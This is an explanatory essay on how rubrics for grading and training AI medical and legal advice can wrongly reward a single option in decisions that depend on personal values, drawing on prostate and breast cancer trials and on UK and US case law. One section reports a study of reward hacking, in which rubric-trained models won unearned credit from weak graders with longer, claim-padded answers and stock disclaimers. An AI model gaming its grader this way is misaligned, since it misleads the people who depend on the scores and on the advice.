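# Patient values and client goals in the grading of medical and legal recommendations

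## What preference-sensitive recommendations are and how rubrics score them

A decision is preference-sensitive if it has at least two options that competent professionals would consider reasonable for the patient's condition or the client's legal position, and the best one depends on what the person values. The choice of operation for early breast cancer is a standard medical example, and whether to accept a settlement offer is a legal one. People now bring such decisions to AI systems, and developers often judge the advice with a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that doctors or lawyers usually write for one particular question. A grader, either a person or another language model, decides which criteria the answer meets. Some developers also train models on the resulting scores. This method causes problems when a criterion names one option as correct but the right option differs from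 person to person.

### Variation in care

In medicine, the idea of preference-sensitive recommendations grew out of research on why neighbouring towns receive such different care. According to *The Dartmouth Atlas of Health Care*, the physician John Wennberg and his colleagues expected their first study of Vermont to show that many people were getting too little care, but found that rates of surgery, hospital admission and spending varied widely across a small and fairly uniform state. This was apparently because doctors were unsure when to use a service and relied on their own habits. Wennberg later distinguished effective care, which nearly every eligible patient should get, from preference-sensitive care, which involves trade-offs.

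The Dartmouth Atlas Project's *Preference-sensitive care* uses breast cancer to explain the difference. Survival is about the same after mastectomy, which removes the whole breast, as after lumpectomy, which removes only the tumour. After a mastectomy, a woman may want a prosthesis or reconstructive surgery. Lumpectomy can involve radiation or chemotherapy, and it leaves a risk that the cancer will return in the same place and require another operation. The woman herself should judge which of these consequences is worse, since she will live with them.

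In practice, where a woman lived seemed to matter more than what she wanted. In 1992–93, 48% of women with early breast cancer on Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, had a lumpectomy if they lived around Elyria, Ohio. The figure was 23% in nearby Cleveland, under 12% in Columbus, and 1% in Rapid City, South Dakota. Women in these places may have wanted different things, but the Dartmouth Atlas Project finds that hard to believe. A reporter found a simpler explanation in Rapid City, where one surgeon did virtually all the breast cancer surgery, strongly favoured mastectomy, and did not offer lumpectomy.

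Better evidence comes from asking patients directly. Canadian researchers looked for people with knee pain, examined and X-rayed them, and identified those for whom surgery was clinically appropriate. Only 14% of that group wanted an operation. When two US group practices gave men with enlarged prostates a decision aid (a tool that sets out the options and helps patients decide what matters most to them), prostate surgery fell by 40%, while the rate at a comparison site did not change. Two practices are a small sample, but both results suggest that a doctor who knows only the clinical facts will often guess wrong about what an informed patient would choose.

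### Shared decision-making and its legal counterpart

The ethical case for asking does not depend on those numbers. *Making Health Care Decisions* (1982), a report by a US government ethics body called the President's Commission, bases informed consent on the patient's well-being and self-determination. Judging what serves a patient's well-being requires knowing the patient, because even a broken limb or mild diabetes may have no single best treatment on medical grounds, and because people rank health differently against their other goals. One of the Commission's examples is a baseball pitcher with an inflamed elbow who would rather keep taking cortisone than change positions. Self-determination means that the choice would still belong to the patient even if an expert, "or a computer", could make it better.

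The Commission limited the patient's choice to medically accepted options. A patient may prefer to hear little about remote risks or ask a trusted doctor to decide, so respecting a patient's values sometimes means giving a plain recommendation.

In shared decision-making, which follows from these principles, the professional explains the options and learns what matters to the patient, and the two then choose together. *Shared Decision Making* (Elwyn, Frosch and colleagues, 2012) divides this process into three steps for use in a clinic. In "choice talk", the clinician makes sure the patient knows there is more than one reasonable option. In "option talk", the clinician explains what each option involves, including its harms and benefits. In "decision talk", the clinician helps the patient work out what matters most and decide. Decision talk comes last because people who have never lived with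 an outcome often have no settled view of it, and a preference they voice at the start may change once they understand the options. Eliciting values, which means asking questions that reveal a person's priorities, limits and tolerance of risk, therefore takes more than one question at the start of the conversation.

Some clinicians object that patients do not want this role, are not capable of it, or will choose badly, and that there is no time. In survey data from the President's Commission, 72% of the public said they would prefer to decide jointly with their doctor, while 88% of physicians believed that patients want the doctor to choose. The survey is more than forty years old and asked about medical decisions in general, so doctors cannot use it to predict what a particular patient wants, but it shows that a profession can badly misjudge its clients' wishes.

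Lawyers have a parallel idea, client-centred counselling, which aims to have the client make the decision and to ensure that it is really the client's own. Dinerstein (1990), in *Client-Centered Counseling*, contrasts it with a traditional model in which the lawyer gathers the facts that fit a legal category, delivers something close to a monologue, and urges the client to accept the recommendation. David Binder and Susan Price's 1977 textbook replaced this with a sequence in which the lawyer first sets out the alternatives and asks the client for more. The two then go through the consequences of each, including social, psychological and economic effects as well as legal ones. Finally, the lawyer helps the client weigh them, and the client decides.

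Binder and Price argue that the decision should be left to the client. The best alternative is the one that will satisfy the client most, and finding it requires knowing how much the client cares about each consequence. By and large, they say, "lawyers cannot know what value clients really place" on those consequences. This last claim is the weak step, since a lawyer who asks carefully may learn a good deal. Binder and Price were also wary of lawyers giving an opinion, because clients are easily swayed by what they guess their lawyer thinks. This reticence drew most of the criticism. Critics objected that it denies guidance to the clients who most need it, that it takes more time than practising lawyers have, and even that withholding an opinion is itself manipulative. Dinerstein defends a moderate version of the approach on grounds of autonomy and regards its claimed better results for clients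 as unproven.

In both professions, the adviser contributes knowledge of the options, and the patient or client decides how much each consideration matters. The law also reserves some of these decisions entirely for the patient or client.

### Three reasons why advice may vary

Two people who seem to have the same problem can rightly receive different advice, either because their values differ or for some other reason.

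- **Facts about the person:** a patient with failing kidneys may need a lower dose of a drug, and a contract clause that binds an employee in one state may be void in the next.
- **Uncertainty in the evidence or the law:** no trial has compared two treatments, or no appellate court has ruled on the point, and competent advisers make different guesses.
- **Values:** two women with the same tumour read the same survival figures, and one most wants to keep her breast while the other most wants to avoid a second operation.

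The subject here is only the differences in values, which some definitions in the medical literature confuse with uncertainty. *Dual equipoise shared decision making*, for example, describes care as preference-sensitive when there is no evidence that one treatment is superior. That is true of many cases, but it suggests that better trials would settle the choice. Breast cancer is a counterexample, since the trials on survival are good and the choice remains open. Another is the President's Commission's case of an injured knee, where surgery has about a 30% chance of reducing the pain and almost no chance of ending it. A patient who knows those odds exactly can still reasonably choose surgery or decline it.

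A decision is preference-sensitive if reasonable people in the same position would still choose differently even if they knew every fact about the person and every probability. Uncertain evidence and preferences can overlap, because weak evidence makes choosing a treatment riskier, and how a person feels about taking risks with their health is one of their values.

### How a rubric produces a score

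Rubrics came to AI from educational testing. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, define one as a structured set of explicit criteria that an evaluator can check independently of each other. In the most fine-grained kind, each criterion is a yes/no statement about the answer. The author gives it a weight, positive for something a good answer should contain and negative for an error or a harm. The score is

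$$s = \frac{\text{sum of the weights of the criteria met}}{\text{sum of the positive weights}}$$

An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one scores 1. Penalties can make the score negative, so benchmarks commonly clip the final score to between 0 and 1.

A hypothetical rubric grades three answers to a woman with early breast cancer who asks which operation to have but doesn't mention her priorities. Answer A explains the facts and recommends lumpectomy. Answer B explains the same facts and asks whether she cares more about keeping the breast or avoiding further surgery. Answer C only tells her to have a lumpectomy.

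| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that survival is about the same after either operation | +5 | yes | yes | no |
| States that cancer can return in the breast after lumpectomy | +3 | yes | yes | no |
| Recommends lumpectomy | +8 | yes | no | yes |
| Claims that mastectomy improves survival | −6 | no | no | no |
| **Score** | | **16/16 = 1.0** | **8/16 = 0.5** | **8/16 = 0.5** |

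The answer closest to shared decision-making gets half marks, the same score as a bare instruction. Three of the four criteria are sound. The fourth causes this result because it treats a matter of values as a matter of fact and carries the largest weight.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) uses a different formula. It gives credit for each negative criterion that an answer avoids and divides by the sum of all weights, ignoring their signs. On the invented rubric, a blank answer would score 6/22, or about 0.27, compared with zero under the first formula. B and C would still tie, well behind A.

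### The same score as a reward

Reinforcement learning scores a model's answers and makes the model more likely to produce answers like those that scored high. In mathematics, the score can come from checking the final result. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) extended the method to questions without a checkable result by using a score from a rubric, called a rubric reward. For each of the roughly 20,000 prompts in their medical training set, they sampled 16 answers from a small model, had a second model grade them against that prompt's rubric, and updated the small model with an algorithm that compares each answer with the others for the same prompt.

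It worked, by the measure they chose. On HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations with rubrics by physicians, their best variant scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than a model whose training reward was simply a judge's rating from 1 to 10. (In that variant the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall rating; adding up the weights did slightly less well.)

Suppose the breast cancer rubric is used in this loop, and eight of the 16 sampled answers recommend lumpectomy, as A does, while the other eight ask the woman about her priorities, as B does. The group average is 0.75, so the answers like A score above it and the answers like B score below it. The update therefore makes answers like A more likely and answers like B less likely. If the rubric were used only for a league table, a good answer would lose some points to the faulty criterion, and a sceptical reader could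 regrade it. In training, the criterion changes how the model answers, and the change may carry over to patients the rubric's author never had in mind.

The way developers write rubrics can add to the problem. Gunjal and colleagues had language models write most of their rubrics from reference answers, and models trained with these rubrics performed better than models trained with rubrics written without reference answers. But if a reference answer recommends one option, the rubric will tend to include a criterion requiring that option.

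Mahmoud and colleagues tested how far training a model to satisfy a rubric can lead it away from good answers. With a weak grader, the model increasingly received credit for criteria it had not met. In medicine, the share of newly credited criteria that a panel of three stronger models unanimously rejected rose from 39% to 65% over training. A stronger grader kept that share between 15% and 21%, but it did not fix the problems in the rubric itself. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), which describes the experiment, reports that judges given the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while judges without it preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. Criteria that reward the presence of some statement carried about 90% of the rubrics' weight, and the trained model had learned to write longer answers with more claims. A stock disclaimer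 can satisfy even a criterion about advising the user to see a healthcare provider.

The link between those criteria and the decline in quality is a correlation, and the experiment did not examine preference-sensitive questions separately. It is still fairly strong indirect evidence about them. If a model drifts towards whatever a rubric fails to penalise, it will surely move towards an option that the rubric names and rewards. A better grader would not help, because it would apply the mistaken criterion more accurately.

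*RubricArmor* (2026) repairs defects in rubrics before training begins, and *MetaRubric* (2026) revises criteria during training in response to the model's errors, while preserving what the rubric's author intended. Preserving that intent is generally sensible, but if the author intended to require "recommends lumpectomy", the revised rubric would presumably still require it.

### Why experts write criteria with one right answer

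Experts have good reasons to write such criteria, mainly that many questions have one right answer. Surgeons everywhere repair broken hips, and the Dartmouth Atlas Project lists no alternative to that or to removing a colorectal cancer. *Medical care epidemiology and unwarranted variation* gives childhood immunisation and aspirin for a heart attack as examples of treatments that close to 100% of eligible patients should receive. Wennberg and Peters, in *Unwarranted Variations in the Quality of Health Care*, want malpractice law to set a standard under which virtually everyone who needs effective care receives it. In law, a client who misses a filing deadline may lose the claim whatever she values. A rubric that accepted any answer to such questions in the name of choice would be dangerous. Preference-sensitive questions also involve many facts that an adviser can get wrong, as the breast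 cancer example shows.

Criteria of this kind are also cheaper to check, because a model can grade them instead of a lawyer. *PRBench* (Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of legal and financial questions, required verdicts on 19,356 criteria for each model tested, far too many to pay lawyers for. A model could do the grading because it agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.61 for the best model grader and 0.59 between two experts. The benchmark's instructions called for criteria on which most readers would reach the same verdict, and a statement such as "recommends accepting the offer" easily meets that requirement. Whether an offer suits a particular client is much harder to grade, and impossible if nobody has recorded what the client wants.

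Such criteria are also hard to challenge. When independent experts reviewed PRBench's rubrics, agreement on their validity was 93.9%. For a point of law or arithmetic, that is strong evidence that a criterion is correct. It is weaker evidence when the criterion picks one acceptable option over another, because professionals who share a habit will also agree. For example, a panel of surgeons who all practised as Rapid City's did would have unanimously approved "recommends mastectomy".

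## Early prostate cancer: a treatment choice with no single best answer

Choosing a treatment for early prostate cancer is a preference-sensitive decision that researchers have studied unusually well. At this stage the cancer has not spread beyond the prostate, a gland below the bladder. Doctors can monitor the cancer and treat it only if it progresses, remove the prostate, or use radiotherapy. A British trial, ProtecT (Prostate Testing for Cancer and Treatment), compared these three options over 15 years. Its results rule out some bad advice and are detailed enough to work out which priorities would make one option better than another for a particular man.

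### Survival and spread in the ProtecT trial

Between 1999 and 2009, 82,429 men aged 50 to 69 took a blood test for prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein whose level can rise with prostate cancer. Doctors diagnosed localised cancer in 2,664 of them, and 1,643 agreed to have their treatment chosen at random. Hamdy, Donovan and colleagues (2023) assigned 545 to active monitoring, 553 to surgery and 545 to radiotherapy, and followed 98% of them for a median of 15 years.

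Men on monitoring had a PSA test every three months in the first year and every six to twelve months after that. If the level rose by 50% within a year, or if the man or his doctor was worried, they reviewed the plan and could switch to treatment. Men in the radiotherapy group also spent three to six months on drugs that suppress male hormones.

Few men died of prostate cancer: 17 in the monitoring group (3.1%), 12 in the surgery group (2.2%) and 16 in the radiotherapy group (2.9%). Differences of this size could easily arise by chance (p = 0.53). The options could still differ, since the 95% confidence interval for surgery against monitoring runs from a 69% reduction in the rate of death from prostate cancer to a 39% increase. But because only about 3 in 100 men on monitoring died of it, even a 69% reduction would mean only about 2 fewer deaths per 100 men over 15 years.

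The cancer spread to other parts of the body more often in the monitoring group (51 men, 9.4%) than in the surgery group (26 men, 4.7%) or the radiotherapy group (27 men, 5.0%). Hamdy and colleagues had expected the extra cases of spread seen at ten years to lead to extra deaths by 15 years, but this did not happen, probably in part because of newer drugs for advanced cancer.

By the end of follow-up, 61% of the monitoring group had had surgery or radiotherapy. In the early years, men often switched to treatment without evidence of progression, which Hamdy and colleagues attributed to anxiety among patients or doctors. Another 24% were alive and had never had treatment for the cancer.

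The figures may not fit every man today. Among men aged 65 or over, 5.9% of those on monitoring died of the cancer, against about 3% in each of the other groups. Two comparable trials found no such pattern, so this may be chance. If it is real, a man's age should change the advice he gets, whatever he values. The trial also began before doctors used modern MRI scans to find and grade these cancers, and more than a third of the men turned out to have intermediate- or high-risk disease. *From Radical Treatment to Structured Active Surveillance*, a review of low-risk prostate cancer, therefore argues that the estimates do not transfer directly to men whom doctors now monitor after confirming that their risk is low. Such men may well do better than the monitoring group did.

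### Side effects

The men also filled in yearly questionnaires about their bladder, bowel and sexual function. *Patient-Reported Outcomes 12 Years after Localized Prostate Cancer Treatment* (Donovan, Hamdy and colleagues) reports the results, which the table shows alongside those for death and cancer spread.

| Outcome | Monitoring | Surgery | Radiotherapy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Died of prostate cancer (15 years) | 3.1% | 2.2% | 2.9% |
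| Cancer spread (15 years) | 9.4% | 4.7% | 5.0% |
| Wore pads for urinary leakage (years 7 to 12) | 9–11% | 18–24% | 3–8% |
| Had erections firm enough for intercourse (year 7) | 30% | 18% | 27% |
| Leaked stool at least once a week (year 12) | 6% | 6% | 12% |
| Got up at least twice a night to urinate (year 12) | 47% | 34% | 48% |

Surgery caused the most urinary leakage but disrupted sleep the least, probably because the prostate no longer pressed on the bladder outlet. Radiotherapy caused the least urinary leakage but the most bowel leakage. Monitoring preserved erections longest, though by year 12 the share of men who still had them was between 13% and 17% in all three groups. Much of the urinary leakage in the monitoring group was among men who had switched to treatment. Of these men, 16% wore pads, compared with 3% of those who stayed on monitoring.

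Surgeons now often operate with robots, which most surgeons in the trial did not use. Studies of newer techniques have found almost identical effects on leakage and sexual function, but they followed patients for only two to five years.

Researchers who use such questionnaires often set a minimum difference that counts as clinically relevant. By one common standard, only the difference in urinary leakage between surgery and radiotherapy would have counted at seven years. Donovan and colleagues chose not to set a minimum, because the same amount of leakage bothers men very differently depending on their age, job and social life. They reported all the outcomes and left each patient to judge which mattered.

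### A threshold for choosing surgery

A short calculation shows how a man's values can decide between surgery and monitoring. It uses only two outcomes, spread and urinary leakage. For every 100 men, surgery prevents spread in about 4.7 (9.4 minus 4.7). It also leaves about 13 more wearing pads by year 12 (24 minus 11). Let $S$ be how bad a man considers spread and $L$ how bad he considers leakage. Surgery is better for him if

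$$4.7 \times S > 13 \times L, \qquad \text{or} \qquad \frac{S}{L} > \frac{13}{4.7} \approx 2.8$$

Two men can therefore agree on every fact in the table and still have reason to choose differently. One who thinks spread is ten times as bad as leakage should choose surgery, while one who thinks it is twice as bad should choose monitoring.

Many men would probably put the ratio well above 2.8, since cancer that spreads sounds far worse than wearing a pad. But the calculation leaves out too much to justify sending them all to surgery.

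One omission is uncertainty in the trial itself. A rough 95% interval for the difference in spread runs from 1.6 to 7.7 men per 100, which would put the threshold anywhere from about 1.7 to about 8. The result also depends on what counts as leakage. By year 12, 15% of the surgery group and 11% of the monitoring group said that leakage was a moderate or severe problem for them. That is a gap of 4 men per 100 instead of 13, and it lowers the threshold to about 0.9. (Leakage of this kind is worse than just wearing a pad, so a man would also give it a larger $L$.)

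Counting sexual function, by contrast, raises the threshold. At year 7, about 12 fewer men per 100 could have intercourse in the surgery group than in the monitoring group. If a man minds losing that ability as much as he minds leakage, his threshold rises to about 5.3, or (13 + 12) / 4.7. This estimate is still crude, because the gap had mostly closed by year 12 and men may differ widely in how much they value a few years of better function.

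Timing also matters, because the side effects of surgery begin at once, whereas the cancer may spread many years later or never. Monitoring also means living with uncertainty. According to *Strategies adopted by men to deal with uncertainty and anxiety*, an interview study of men in the trial, staff told them that the cancer might progress unnoticed and that they might miss the chance of a cure. Not everyone can put such a possibility out of their mind between blood tests.

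The most serious omission is radiotherapy, which reduced spread almost as much as surgery did, with less urinary leakage than either alternative. If spread and urinary leakage were all that mattered, nearly every man should choose it. But the calculation leaves out the outcomes that count against radiotherapy, such as the 6 extra men per 100 who leaked stool every week, and the course of hormone drugs. Anyone who does this calculation for a patient has already made a value judgment by choosing which outcomes to include.

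### Two answers and an invented rubric

Suppose a man with early prostate cancer asks an AI system what he should do, and an expert has written a rubric for grading the answer. This invented rubric gives 10 points for recommending monitoring, 5 for saying that death rates are similar, 5 for describing the side effects and 2 for asking about the man's priorities.

In one answer, the system explains the facts and recommends monitoring without asking the patient anything. In another, it explains the same facts and asks what matters most to him. He replies that he understands the death rates but dreads the cancer spreading, and would much rather wear a pad than have bowel trouble. The system then recommends surgery. The last column of the table shows what happens if the system gets the same reply but still recommends monitoring.

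| Criterion | Weight | Doesn't ask, recommends monitoring | Asks, recommends surgery | Asks, recommends monitoring anyway |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends active monitoring | +10 | yes | no | yes |
| States that death rates are similar | +5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Describes the side effects | +5 | yes | yes | yes |
| Asks about the man's priorities | +2 | no | yes | yes |
| **Score** | | **20/22 = 0.91** | **12/22 = 0.55** | **22/22 = 1.0** |

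The recommendation that fits the man's values gets the lowest score, and asking him and then ignoring what he said earns full marks.

Giving more weight to the question about priorities would not solve this. If asking earned 10 points instead of 2, the answer that never asks and the answer that recommends surgery would tie at 20/30, and the one that disregards the man's reply would still get a perfect score. The criterion about monitoring would have to depend on what he said.

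The rubric's author could reasonably reply that doctors have treated too many of these cancers. Hamdy and colleagues say that aggressive treatment can do more harm than good, and a system that recommended surgery to every frightened man would leave many with unnecessary side effects. But the remedy they propose is for men to consider the trade-offs before they choose. A rubric can support that, and be correct for every patient, by taking points away from an answer that claims the man will die if he chooses monitoring, or that omits the side effects of surgery.

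### Why doctors cannot fill in the values

Mulley, Trimble and Elwyn (2012), in *Patients’ preferences matter*, collected evidence that experienced doctors often don't know what most patients care about. This weakens the case for an author naming one option on the basis of doctors' experience. Mulley and colleagues use the term "preference diagnosis" for a doctor's estimate of what a patient would choose if fully informed, and argue that it matters about as much as the medical diagnosis.

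Their most striking figures concern breast cancer. Doctors believed 71% of patients would rate keeping the breast as a top priority, but only 7% did. Doctors also believed 96% of patients considering chemotherapy would give top priority to living as long as possible, but the actual figure was 59%. No doctor thought avoiding a prosthesis was important to women considering reconstruction, but 35% of the women said it was.

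All three comparisons cite the same 2010 study, so the exact numbers call for some caution. Mulley and Elwyn also had professional ties to organisations that make decision aids, and the report argues for a change in health policy. Some of its other evidence is weaker than it looks. The 40% fall in surgery for enlarged prostates, for example, came from an observational study. A later randomised trial found the same reduction and a British one found an increase, but both were too small to be conclusive. The breast cancer gaps are so wide, though, that doctors' estimates would still be far wrong even if the figures contained a large error.

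Doctors can't correct for this by imagining themselves as the patient. Mulley and colleagues cite research in which doctors made different choices for themselves than they recommended to others. A better survey wouldn't be enough either, because if 59% of patients put living as long as possible first, a criterion that suits them may lead to the wrong advice for the other 41%.

Such errors also tend to go unnoticed. Mulley and colleagues describe Susan, a 78-year-old with heart failure and breast cancer, whose surgeon insisted on a mastectomy. The operation went well and the pathologist confirmed the cancer. Afterwards she learned that a friend of the same age had turned down surgery and taken hormone therapy, expecting to die of something else first. Susan would have done the same if she had known she could. She told nobody, and the hospital had no reason to think anything had gone wrong.

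Mulley and colleagues also distinguish between the outcomes people want and the treatment they want, which helps in deciding what to ask. People usually find it easier to name the outcomes, and a firm request for a treatment may rest on a misunderstanding. For example, most patients with stable angina, a kind of chest pain, wrongly believed that opening or bypassing a blocked artery would make a heart attack less likely. Similarly, a man who says he wants his prostate removed may think the operation will save his life.

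An adviser should therefore find out what the patient fears about the cancer spreading. If he fears dying, ProtecT gives him little reason to prefer surgery. If he dreads having advanced cancer and taking hormone drugs for years, the case for surgery is much stronger, since 7.2% of the surgery group started long-term hormone treatment, compared with 12.7% of the monitoring group.

### How UK law divides the decision

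British judges have had to rule on which parts of a medical choice are up to the doctor. Under the traditional professional practice test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion supports what she did. In *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015), the UK Supreme Court stopped using that test to decide which risks a patient should be told about.

Mrs Montgomery had diabetes and was anxious about a vaginal birth. Her doctor knew there was a 9–10% risk that the baby's shoulders would get stuck, an emergency for both mother and child, but didn't tell her. The doctor's policy was not to mention this risk because most women who knew of it would ask for a caesarean section, which she thought was against their interests. The baby was badly hurt during the birth. Like the author of the invented rubric, the doctor had weighed the trade-off once and applied the result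 to all her patients.

The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of any material risk of a recommended treatment and of any reasonable alternative. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would be likely to think it significant, or if the doctor knows, or should know, that this particular patient would. This depends on how likely the harm is, how it would affect the patient's life, and how much they want the benefits of the treatment. For a man with prostate cancer, the risk of leakage might be material because of his job.

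The doctor may still recommend an option and explain why, and a patient may decline to discuss the risks. But the UK Supreme Court described the doctor's role as a dialogue, and said that piling technical information on a patient or getting a signature on a form does not fulfil it. A rubric that gives points only for listing side effects would also fall short of this standard.

*Montgomery* left open who decides which alternatives are reasonable. The UK Supreme Court answered this in *McCulloch and others v Forth Valley Health Board* (2023). Mr McCulloch had been in hospital with chest pains. His cardiologist did not mention anti-inflammatory drugs, because he was not in pain when she saw him and there was no clear diagnosis of pericarditis, an inflammation around the heart. He died the day after he went home. His family argued that she should have told him about the drugs, but the court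 ruled that the professional practice test still governs which treatments are reasonable.

The judges gave the example of a condition with ten possible treatments. If a doctor concludes that only four are reasonable, and a responsible body of medical opinion supports her, she need not mention the other six. She must explain all four, not just the one she prefers. The judges reasoned that a doctor should not have to offer a treatment she considers unsuitable, such as a drug that would interact dangerously with others the patient takes. They also worried that patients would otherwise get too much information to decide well, and that doctors couldn't predict which options a court would later call reasonable.

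The family's lawyers objected that a doctor's view of what is "clinically suitable" can contain a value judgment. The court rejected their proposed test, but the objection has some merit for prostate cancer. It is easy to accept a doctor ruling out a dangerous combination of drugs, but harder to accept a urologist considering surgery unreasonable for a low-risk cancer because she thinks the reduced risk of spread isn't worth the urinary leakage. She has made a trade-off that the patient might make differently, and if enough of her colleagues agree with her, the law may not require her to mention surgery.

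These rulings set the minimum a doctor must do to avoid liability for negligence in the UK, and good advice requires more. Their division of decisions between doctor and patient still suits a rubric. Experts can specify which options an answer must cover, which facts it must get right and which treatments would be unsafe, while the recommendation among the remaining options depends on the patient. Experts should not leave out an option only because it involves a trade-off that the patient could weigh for himself.

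## Settlement and plea decisions: choices that belong to the client

American lawyers must tell a client about a settlement offer, even if they and their colleagues consider it unreasonable. They may argue against the client's choice but must follow it, even if every other lawyer would choose differently. British doctors, by contrast, need not mention a treatment that they and a responsible body of their colleagues consider unreasonable.

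### Who decides under the Model Rules

The American Bar Association publishes Model Rules of Professional Conduct, and each state adopts its own version. Rule 1.2(a) requires a lawyer to abide by the client's decisions about the objectives of a case and to consult the client about the means. It also leaves to the client the decision whether to settle and, in a criminal case, how to plead, whether to waive a jury trial and whether to testify. The Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Scope of Representation and Allocation of Authority Between Client and Lawyer* has nearly the same wording.

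The list doesn't quite fit the distinction between objectives and means. *§4.3 RPC 1.2*, a guide for lawyers in Washington State, points out that waiving a jury and testifying would usually count as means, yet the client decides both. Someone writing a legal rubric therefore can't assume that the lawyer decides every question about how to run a trial.

Under Rule 1.4, a lawyer must explain matters well enough for the client to make informed decisions, and must normally tell the client promptly about any settlement offer. Rule 2.1 requires candid advice, which may cover moral, economic, social and political considerations as well as the law. A comment in Washington Courts' *RPC 2.1 Advisor* adds that candid advice often involves facts and alternatives the client would rather not face. The rules thus give lawyers more room to offer opinions than Binder and Price did in their textbook on client-centred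 counselling.

Rule 1.14 covers clients whose capacity to make decisions is diminished, for example by age or mental illness. The lawyer must keep the relationship as normal as possible. If the client can't protect their own interests and faces substantial harm, the lawyer may take protective action, such as consulting the family or asking a court to appoint a guardian. In its comment on the rule, the ABA suggests that lawyers judge capacity by considering whether the client can explain the reasoning behind a decision, whether the decision is fair, and whether it is consistent with the client's known long-term commitments and values, which the lawyer can judge only after asking about them.

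### McCoy v. Louisiana

The U.S. Supreme Court case *McCoy v. Louisiana* (2018) severely tested the client's authority. In May 2008, a gunman killed the mother, stepfather and son of Robert McCoy's estranged wife. The evidence against McCoy was overwhelming. His mother-in-law had screamed his first name during an emergency call, her phone was in the car he abandoned, and he had the murder weapon when police arrested him. McCoy insisted that he had been in another state and that corrupt police had killed the victims when a drug deal went wrong. A court-appointed commission found him competent to stand trial.

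McCoy's parents hired a lawyer, Larry English. A US death penalty trial has two phases, one to decide guilt and one to decide the sentence, and English concluded that McCoy's only hope of avoiding a death sentence was to admit the killings in the first phase. McCoy was furious and told him not to. Two days before the trial, McCoy tried to dismiss English, but the judge refused and told English that trial decisions were the lawyer's to make.

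English then told the jury that his client had "committed three murders", but argued that McCoy's mental state ruled out the intent needed for first-degree murder. McCoy protested to the judge and later testified to his alibi. The jury convicted him and returned three death verdicts. The Louisiana Supreme Court upheld the verdicts because English had reasonably believed that his plan gave McCoy the best chance of avoiding a death sentence.

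The U.S. Supreme Court ordered a new trial by six votes to three. Writing for the majority, Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg accepted that English's plan may have been the best way to avoid a death sentence, but said McCoy might not have shared that aim. A defendant may want above all to avoid admitting that he killed members of his family. He may also find life in prison not worth living and prefer to risk death for a very small chance of acquittal. In her view, insisting on innocence is a choice about the client's objectives, so the lawyer cannot override it as a matter of strategy.

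A convicted person who complains about a lawyer's mistakes ordinarily has to show that they harmed his case. McCoy did not have to show this, because the issue was his autonomy and not his lawyer's competence. Someone grading only the lawyer's strategy could have given it a high score and missed the violation.

The ruling applies only if the client has said what he wants. In an earlier case, *Florida v. Nixon*, the defendant barely responded when his lawyer discussed a similar plan, and the Court found no violation in the lawyer going ahead with it. By analogy, an AI system could reasonably recommend a default to someone who won't state a preference, as long as it has asked for one.

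The Louisiana court had also worried that presenting the alibi would make English a party to perjury. The majority answered that English thought McCoy believed his story. English could doubt that story and still pursue McCoy's goal by making the state prove its case.

Justice Samuel Alito argues in his dissent, in the text published by FindLaw, that English never conceded first-degree murder. English admitted one element of the crime, that McCoy killed the victims, but strongly contested another, whether McCoy had the necessary intent. Arguing the conspiracy theory would have destroyed English's credibility with the jury that also had to decide whether McCoy should live. McCoy's new lawyer had suggested that English could have ignored the killings and argued only about intent. Alito replied that the supposed constitutional right then depended on whether English said one extra sentence.

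Alito also expected such conflicts to be very rare, "like a rare plant that blooms every decade or so". That prediction looks doubtful. The majority pointed to three other state supreme courts that had faced the same conflict in the previous twenty years. The issue returned to the Court in October 2025, when it refused to halt the execution of Charles Crawford, whose lawyers had ignored his instructions by conceding his guilt and arguing insanity. Sotomayor (2025) dissented with two colleagues in *Charles Ray Crawford v. Mississippi*, noting that lower courts still disagree about whether *McCoy* applies to older convictions like Crawford's.

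Alito's other point has held up better. In *United States v. Rosemond* (2020), a federal appeals court ruled that a lawyer may admit one element of a crime over the client's objection. The Congressional Research Service's *Criminal Defendant’s Sixth Amendment Right to Autonomy in Maintaining Innocence* (2018) identifies another open question, which is how much control to give defendants who are competent to stand trial but act against their own interests because of mental illness.

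### One offer, two clients

Settling a civil claim rarely involves stakes this high, but it shows more exactly how the right advice depends on the client. Suppose someone who is suing has an offer of $120,000. If she refuses it, she has a 50% chance of winning $300,000 at trial and a 50% chance of winning nothing. The trial costs her $20,000 either way. Its expected value, or the average result if she could repeat the trial many times, is

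$$0.5 \times \$300{,}000 - \$20{,}000 = \$130{,}000$$

This is $10,000 more than the offer, so a lawyer who considers only the average would tell her to reject it. But she gets only one trial. If she starts with $50,000, settling guarantees her a total of $170,000, while a trial leaves her with either $330,000 or $30,000.

Economists model caution of this kind with a utility function, which gives a number for how good each level of wealth is for a person. A common choice is the logarithm, which treats every doubling of wealth as an equal improvement. If a client's starting wealth is $w$, the trial is worth the same to her as a guaranteed payment $c$, where

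$$\ln(w + c) = \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(w + 280{,}000) + \tfrac{1}{2}\ln(w - 20{,}000)$$

$$c = \sqrt{(w + 280{,}000)(w - 20{,}000)} - w$$

For the client with $50,000, $c$ is about $49,500. The offer is more than twice that, so she should settle. For a company with $10 million and the same claim, $c$ is about $128,900, which is more than the offer, so it should go to trial. For a client with exactly $1 million, $c$ equals the $120,000 offer, so settling and going to trial are equally good.

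The right choice depends on a client's values, including how cautious she is, as well as on facts such as her wealth. Another person with $50,000 who doesn't mind risk would value the trial at the full $130,000 and should refuse the offer. The logarithm is only a convenient assumption about how cautious people are. Savings can also be a poor measure of what someone can afford to lose, since a young surgeon with $50,000 will recover from a lost trial much more easily than a retired cleaner with the same amount. An adviser would have to ask about both the client's finances and her attitude to risk.

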